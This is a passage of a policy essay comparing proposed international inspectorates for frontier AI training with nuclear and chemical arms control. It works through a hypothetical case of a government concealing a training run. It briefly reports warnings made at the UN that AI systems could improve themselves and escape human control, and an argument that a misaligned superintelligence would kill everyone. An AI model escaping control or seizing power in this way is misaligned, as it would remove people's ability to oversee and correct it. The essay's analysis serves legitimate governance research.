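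The Chinese measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China. The government plans broader AI legislation that could close this gap. For now, regulators in China, as in Europe, supervise a developer much more closely when it launches a product than when it trains a model.

Chinese inspections do little to reassure other governments. An official who reports to the Chinese government may know exactly what a Chinese company is training, but the US government has no reason to take that official's word for it, and China has no more reason to trust an American institute. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union solved this problem by sending their own inspectors to each other's sites. No current law gives the United States or China that right over the other's AI companies.

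### Armies and intelligence agencies

The EU's rules apply to public bodies as well as companies, but *Article 2* (Mishcon de Reya) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to member states and that international law governs military activity.

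The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so the Act still covers a system that a company sells to both an army and the public, but not a version built only for the army. This distinction is workable for finished products but hard to apply in a data centre, where the same chips may process civilian and military work at different times. A government that wanted to hide a training run could call it defence work and turn the officials away.

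Governments can check their own military AI through bodies such as internal auditors and parliamentary committees. These may catch waste or illegal conduct, but they do not report to rivals. Outside inspectors have no general right to examine any country's military AI. The recognised nuclear powers likewise keep the IAEA out of their weapons programmes, but shutting inspectors out may have worse consequences for AI, because an army can use a model that a company trained for ordinary customers.

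In November 2026 governments at the United Nations decided to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Until governments agree on a text, inspectors have no rules to check compliance against. Even a clear ban would be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human to approve each attack can look identical to one that does not. The difference may be a single software setting, which operators can change after the inspectors leave.

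## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate, and how far the model fits

Officials who answer to one government cannot reassure its rivals, so researchers have been designing an international body that might. The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became popular in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, both suggested it. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, objected that AI and nuclear technology were too different for the same kind of agency.

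### Four designs

Belfield (2024) says the early calls lacked a concrete plan and, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one for an International AI Agency that would grow in five stages. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new treaty organisation that would deal with industry as the OPCW does and run a monitoring network like the CTBTO's. Daley considers a narrower bargain, in which the United States and China would warn each other about large training runs without limiting them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes furthest. It wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, and its *Summary* (2026) outlines a treaty that would ban most large-scale training.

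| Design | Members | What inspectors could do | What leads to a closer look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Countries with AI safety institutes, then a wider group | Compare companies' reports with outside tests, monitor chips remotely, and later audit data centres | A training run above a compute threshold |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Any state that joins the treaty | Monitor power, chip exports and cloud computing all the time, and visit the largest sites | An automatic alarm or a member's request |
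| Daley | The United States and China, with help from other states that host chips | Compare records of chip use with lists of chips, and visit under managed access | Evidence of an undeclared run |
| MIRI | A coalition led by the United States and China | Monitor all but the smallest groups of AI chips | A unanimous decision by the two leading members |

Belfield's agency would start by testing new models, as the British and American institutes already do. Institutes in about ten countries would then share their methods, and international summits would turn these into common standards. Monitoring would come later, beginning with officials checking that companies had published the documents they promised. An auditor might also send coded challenges to chips picked at random. A chip that did not respond in time would probably be busy, perhaps with an undeclared training run. The auditor would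 learn nothing about the work itself, which protects the company but makes it impossible to tell a forbidden job from a permitted one. Visits to data centres would be the last stage.

To persuade countries to join, Belfield would let them import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while every item that nuclear exporters control has at least six manufacturers. Controlling the chip supply gives the agency strong leverage over importers, but none over the country that controls the exports. The gradual approach also has a precedent, since the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power stations. But the IAEA took decades to develop, and Belfield accepts that an AI agency might take decades too.

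Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an automatic alarm because governments have been reluctant to accuse each other. Unusual power use or chip purchases would trigger an inspection without any state having to request one. False alarms would be the main difficulty. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every day and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would raise 3,650 false alarms a year. To keep the number to 200, about as many visits as the OPCW makes, it could be wrong only once in 1,825 checks. Governments would have to agree on how sensitive to make the alarm, and would probably argue about unexplained signals much as they once argued about whether tremors were earthquakes or nuclear tests.

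Daley's arrangement would be less demanding for governments, because both countries could go on building whatever they liked. Companies that train models or operate large groups of chips would have to keep tamper-evident records, and a secretariat run jointly by the two governments would check them. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow, from extra inspections to the loss of access to each other's markets. These checks would do little to reassure people who think the models themselves are too dangerous to build, but they would give each government time to respond to the other's projects without having to slow down its own.

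MIRI's treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations and forbid any above 10^24, which 1,000 modern chips could perform in about a month. It would cover groups of as few as 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, so inspectors would have far more sites to watch than under the other plans. The unanimity rule is a serious weakness because it would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own data centres, which the other would most want to see. No member can veto a challenge inspection by the OPCW.

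Other proposals change who decides when to act. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, whose members would pause AI development once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Scientists would then make the decision, but they work for governments and need developers' permission to study unreleased models, so the institutes might hesitate or disagree. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors can check compliance with constraints on both development and deployment. Auditors are more likely to get into a company that sells to the public than into a state programme, where the government can keep them out.

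### The Security Council debate

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI, called by France, that month's president. Altman briefed the Council, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. All four speakers said that the speed of development was creating risks and problems for regulators, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

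The five permanent members of the UN Security Council drew different conclusions. France wanted common rules and stronger oversight under the UN, and Britain wanted AI companies to be more open. China called for cooperation and for equal attention to development and security. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. That position would give international inspectors little to enforce. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide on its own controls, which would rule out international inspectors with a right of entry.

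Belfield wrote in 2024 that the main governments agreed remarkably closely about the threat AI could pose to national security. The meeting partly supports this, but governments that share this concern still disagree about what to do.

A treaty would avoid the Council's veto. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary, points to the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996. One state was blocking the text in negotiations that required consensus, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. A majority can adopt a treaty but cannot make a state that objects to it admit inspectors.

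Relations between the United States and China are also poor. China has helped launch a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some American policy experts see as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led group. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes a dispute over whether Chinese companies copied abilities from American models. The US Treasury secretary suggested sanctions in response.

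Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he says that verifying a comprehensive ban is technically almost impossible, because the most advanced work may be secret and AI has many users, spreads quickly and is built into many other systems. He is surely right about a ban on AI as a whole. His argument is weaker against a rule that covers only very large training runs, because these need thousands of chips and most AI users could never carry them out.

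### A test case

A hypothetical government has agreed to declare every training run above 10^26 operations. It owns a data centre with 60,000 AI chips inside a military research compound, and has declared that the chips do climate and engineering calculations. On 1 March it secretly starts a run of 10^26 operations that will end 48 days later, on 18 April. On 11 March a rival's analysts notice from satellite images that the cooling system is running at full capacity.

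The table shows what three kinds of inspection body could do if they followed the rules of their older counterparts.

| Body | What it could learn | Earliest result | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel without access, like the UN panel on North Korea | How many chips the centre probably has and how much power it uses | A public report in April or later | Any of the panel's experts, then any member of its committee |
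| Treaty inspectorate, like the OPCW | The number of chips, how cables connect them, and what staff and records show | Entry by 16 March, and the end of the visit by 20 March | The host, or three-quarters of the governing council |
| Reciprocal inspectors, as under the INF Treaty | Much the same, but with a rival's engineers looking | Entry on 12 or 13 March | The host |

The panel would collect invoices for the chips, customs papers and satellite images. These might show that the government owned enough hardware for the run, but not that the run was under way. In 2017 a finished report from the panel on North Korea took four weeks to get from its committee to the public. At that speed, even a report completed on the day of the suspicion would not appear until 8 April, and the panel would also have to wait for the accused government's reply. If an expert from that country sat on the panel,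 the consensus rule would let that expert keep the case out of the report. A group of governments outside the UN could publish sooner, but neutral countries would be less likely to believe it.

Even if the host delayed OPCW-style inspectors as long as the rules allow, they would be inside by 16 March, with less than a third of the run complete. But the host would have had five days to save the unfinished model, stop the run and load some climate software. The model's files could fit on a memory card, so watching the vehicles leaving the site would not help. After the inspectors left on 20 March, the host could restart the run and finish it around 27 April, nine days later than it would have without the visit.

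Inspectors would do much better if evidence collection had begun before the accusation. By 11 March the chips would have done about 600,000 chip-days of secret work, a fifth of the run. If sealed meters and signed records from the chips covered those ten days, the host would have to produce climate calculations that matched the readings and records. Forging that much work would be harder than changing the software before a visit. The case supports Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose system relies mainly on continuous monitoring and uses visits as a backup.

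Reciprocal inspectors would be the fastest. Under the INF Treaty they could reach a declared site about 25 hours after giving notice. MIRI has suggested similar visits to data centres, modelled on the START treaty, to count chips and look for tampering. A team living next to the site, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, might notice the change on the first day. No committee could block an inspection, but the host could, as Russia did when it barred American inspectors in 2022. The host would then lose its own right to inspect the other side. The host would also have the strongest reason to hide things from these inspectors, because they would work for the government most able to copy its methods. If they found something, other countries would have only a rival government's claim as evidence.

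The results change if the government never declared the data centre. Reciprocal inspectors would have no right to go there. A treaty inspectorate could demand a challenge inspection, but only if somebody gave it the location. The panel would be no worse off, since it never had access to any site. Its invoices and satellite images might lead the inspectors there.

### Proving compliance without exposing secrets

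Inspectors in the test case would learn more than whether the government had broken the rule. They might find out how quickly it could assemble computing power, where its equipment was unreliable, and which sites served its army. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but a rival could use the same information against it in a crisis or a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, think this conflict explains why arms control is so rare.

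Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare ballistic missile silos with biotechnology. States can use satellites to count silos, which are easy to recognise and have no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and the factory around it may be full of valuable secrets. An AI data centre is large and visible like a silo, but inspectors would have to look closely at the work inside, as they would in a biotechnology factory.

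Daley argues that the fear of spying can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves them less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying.

Advances in AI could make governments less willing to accept monitoring, because better software can extract more from the same data. Simple reports on chip use, collected over time, might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, especially when combined with data on its hiring and electricity use. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with a better system.

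Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. A filterable system would separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what it had collected, kept and passed on. The OPCW's blinded instrument already does something similar for chemicals. For AI, researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley calls it a conjecture that this would work against a determined state.

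Arms inspectors have long faced the conflict between openness and secrecy, and they have handled it when they had a narrow question to answer. Under New START, they could count warheads without seeing their design. Better monitoring also does not always make agreement harder. Progress in seismology made a test ban easier to verify, and governments readily shared the data, probably because earthquake recordings reveal few secrets. Daley's loop is a plausible warning about AI, where ordinary data could reveal more, but nobody has yet observed it in an AI agreement.

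The prospects for an AI inspectorate depend heavily on how much doubt about compliance governments will accept. Daley cites the arms control historian Nancy Gallagher, who found that politics, as well as measurement, determined what counted as adequate verification of nuclear agreements. Opponents of a test ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion in a cavern, and treated any remaining chance of this as a reason to reject the treaty. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, advises designers of AI agreements to avoid such worst-case standards, and to settle their definitions and bring together experts from different countries before a political opportunity arises. Daley also proposes that independent teams test the ways of cheating that critics suggest, and publish how likely they are to succeed.

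AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) offers another answer, which is for the United States and China to give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. It is a reply to sceptics who think a deal with China must wait for futuristic technology. This access could start soon and would make cheating inside those companies much harder. But governments and companies would have to give up the secrecy they have usually fought hardest to keep, and the audits would not cover an undeclared military project.

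The Lowy Institute suggests choosing inspectors from countries without leading AI companies. Such a country would have no developer of its own to favour and less use for a rival's methods. The institute gives Australia as an example but concedes that China is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral. Inspectors from several unaligned countries might be easier to accept, but an inspector of any nationality can pass secrets to a foreign company or government.

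### Difficulties that older inspectorates have faced

Private companies build most advanced AI, but that doesn't have to rule out inspections, since the OPCW regularly inspects private chemical plants. Belfield expects regulators to need to watch only five to ten of the largest AI companies. That number seems too low if smaller developers can build models with dangerous abilities using less computing power. Daley adds that cloud providers, chip makers and export control officials would all have to take part, and that each has different secrets to protect.

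AI companies may be more willing to accept inspections than the drug companies that resisted biological inspections. In July 2026, according to AI Frontiers, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. But helping to develop such tools commits a company to much less than letting foreign inspectors use them on its models.

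The same chips can be used for permitted and prohibited work, which is also a familiar kind of problem for arms inspectors. Nuclear and chemical inspectors cope fairly well because they can measure enrichment or test for a forbidden chemical. Their experience is useful for a rule about the size of a training run, which they could also measure. It helps much less with a rule against dangerous abilities, which have no equivalent of a chemical formula.

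Recruiting inspectors would be expensive, given what AI engineers earn, but governments could afford it. Two hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, roughly twice the OPCW's whole budget. By comparison, Belfield expects the data centre for the largest training run of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Many inspectors would not need to be leading engineers, because technicians can count chips and check seals. Loyalty might be a harder problem than pay, because an inspector who hoped to work for an AI company afterwards might avoid offending it, and one who had seen a developer's methods would be valuable to its competitors.

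Critics also question whether the IAEA is a good model. Belfield replies that, according to most assessments, it has been very successful at setting standards and detecting violations. Lawfare says any AI version would have to solve the problems that the IAEA and the OPCW have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. Both can be right, because these inspectors have often recognised that something was wrong but been unable to make a government correct it.

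Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear comparison creates unrealistic expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Sector rules may well be better for AI in hospitals or cars, but they would not cover the military data centre in the test case, which sells no product and belongs to no regulated industry.

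### A leader that does not want inspectors

A country that is ahead in AI may see inspection as a way for its rivals to slow it down. A simple calculation shows how this changes the task. Let G be what a government gains from an undeclared training run if nobody detects it, L what it loses if inspectors catch it in time to stop the run, and p the probability that they do. Cheating is worthwhile if

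(1 − p) × G > p × L

so inspectors can deter it only if p is greater than G ÷ (G + L). When the gain and the loss are equal, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need 90 per cent, and if it is 99 times the loss, they need 99 per cent. A government that expected one run to give it a permanent lead would think the gain enormous, and no realistic inspection could deter it.

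One proposal is for the leading country to share some of its technology with countries that agree not to pursue the most dangerous kinds. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a mathematical study of technology races, finds that this can work when the lead is neither too small nor too large. Intuitively, a country that is only just ahead could lose its lead by sharing, while one that is very far ahead has little reason to trade technology for its rivals' restraint. The nuclear system includes a similar exchange, in which countries accept IAEA safeguards and the agency helps them use nuclear technology peacefully. Belfield would give the AI agency the same two roles. In the nuclear case, though, the exchange mainly restrains the followers, not the recognised nuclear powers.

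Others argue that the leader has less to gain than it thinks. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher argues that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including its owner. If that is true, G is negative and a well-informed government would not want to cheat. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) likewise treats restraint by both countries as the rational choice for each. These arguments depend on what governments believe. A government that trusts its engineers to control the system will still expect to gain from building it, and may be especially afraid that a less careful rival will build it first.

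A government with a lead does not always oppose inspection. In 1963, the United States wanted more inspection visits than Moscow would accept. But missile inspectors never had to deal with the possibility that a single project could create a lasting monopoly.

### Rules that age and models that spread

Arms control rules have changed before, but slowly. The IAEA took four years to agree on the Additional Protocol. If training became six times more efficient every year, developers would need only about 1/1,300 of the computing power for the same result after four years, so a computing threshold that took that long to revise would be useless for most of the period.

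If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its own thresholds as guesses and suggests that such numbers might not belong in the treaty text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. Keeping the numbers out of the treaty would make them easier to change, but if every update needed the consent of both the United States and China, whichever country benefited from the old threshold could block a new one. A technical body with its own authority could act faster, as UNSCOM did when it set new missile limits in 1994. But UNSCOM was imposing limits on a defeated country, whereas great powers would be giving up a say over their own AI programmes.

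Daley notes that some models gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without another training run. An inspectorate that monitored only training would miss these gains, even if its members kept lowering the threshold.

A trained model is also much harder to remove than a weapon, because nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) warns that once a developer openly releases a model, very little can prevent its spread. Users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data.

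Belfield replies that training is physical, even if the finished model is not, and that inspectors can monitor it as they monitor uranium enrichment. Scher and Thiergart would also keep the model's files inside a secure data centre and watch that building closely. Both ideas are sensible, but they work only if inspectors act before anyone copies the model elsewhere.

Late detection also weakens deterrence. The calculation above assumed that a government caught cheating would lose what it had gained. If it has already copied the model, it keeps G and suffers only the penalty L. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever G is greater than p × L, so even certain detection will not deter it if G is larger than L. Daley therefore wants evidence from the chips during training and a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run. In the test case, by 18 April the inspectors would have had to show that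 the run was illegal and other governments would have had to persuade the host to stop it.
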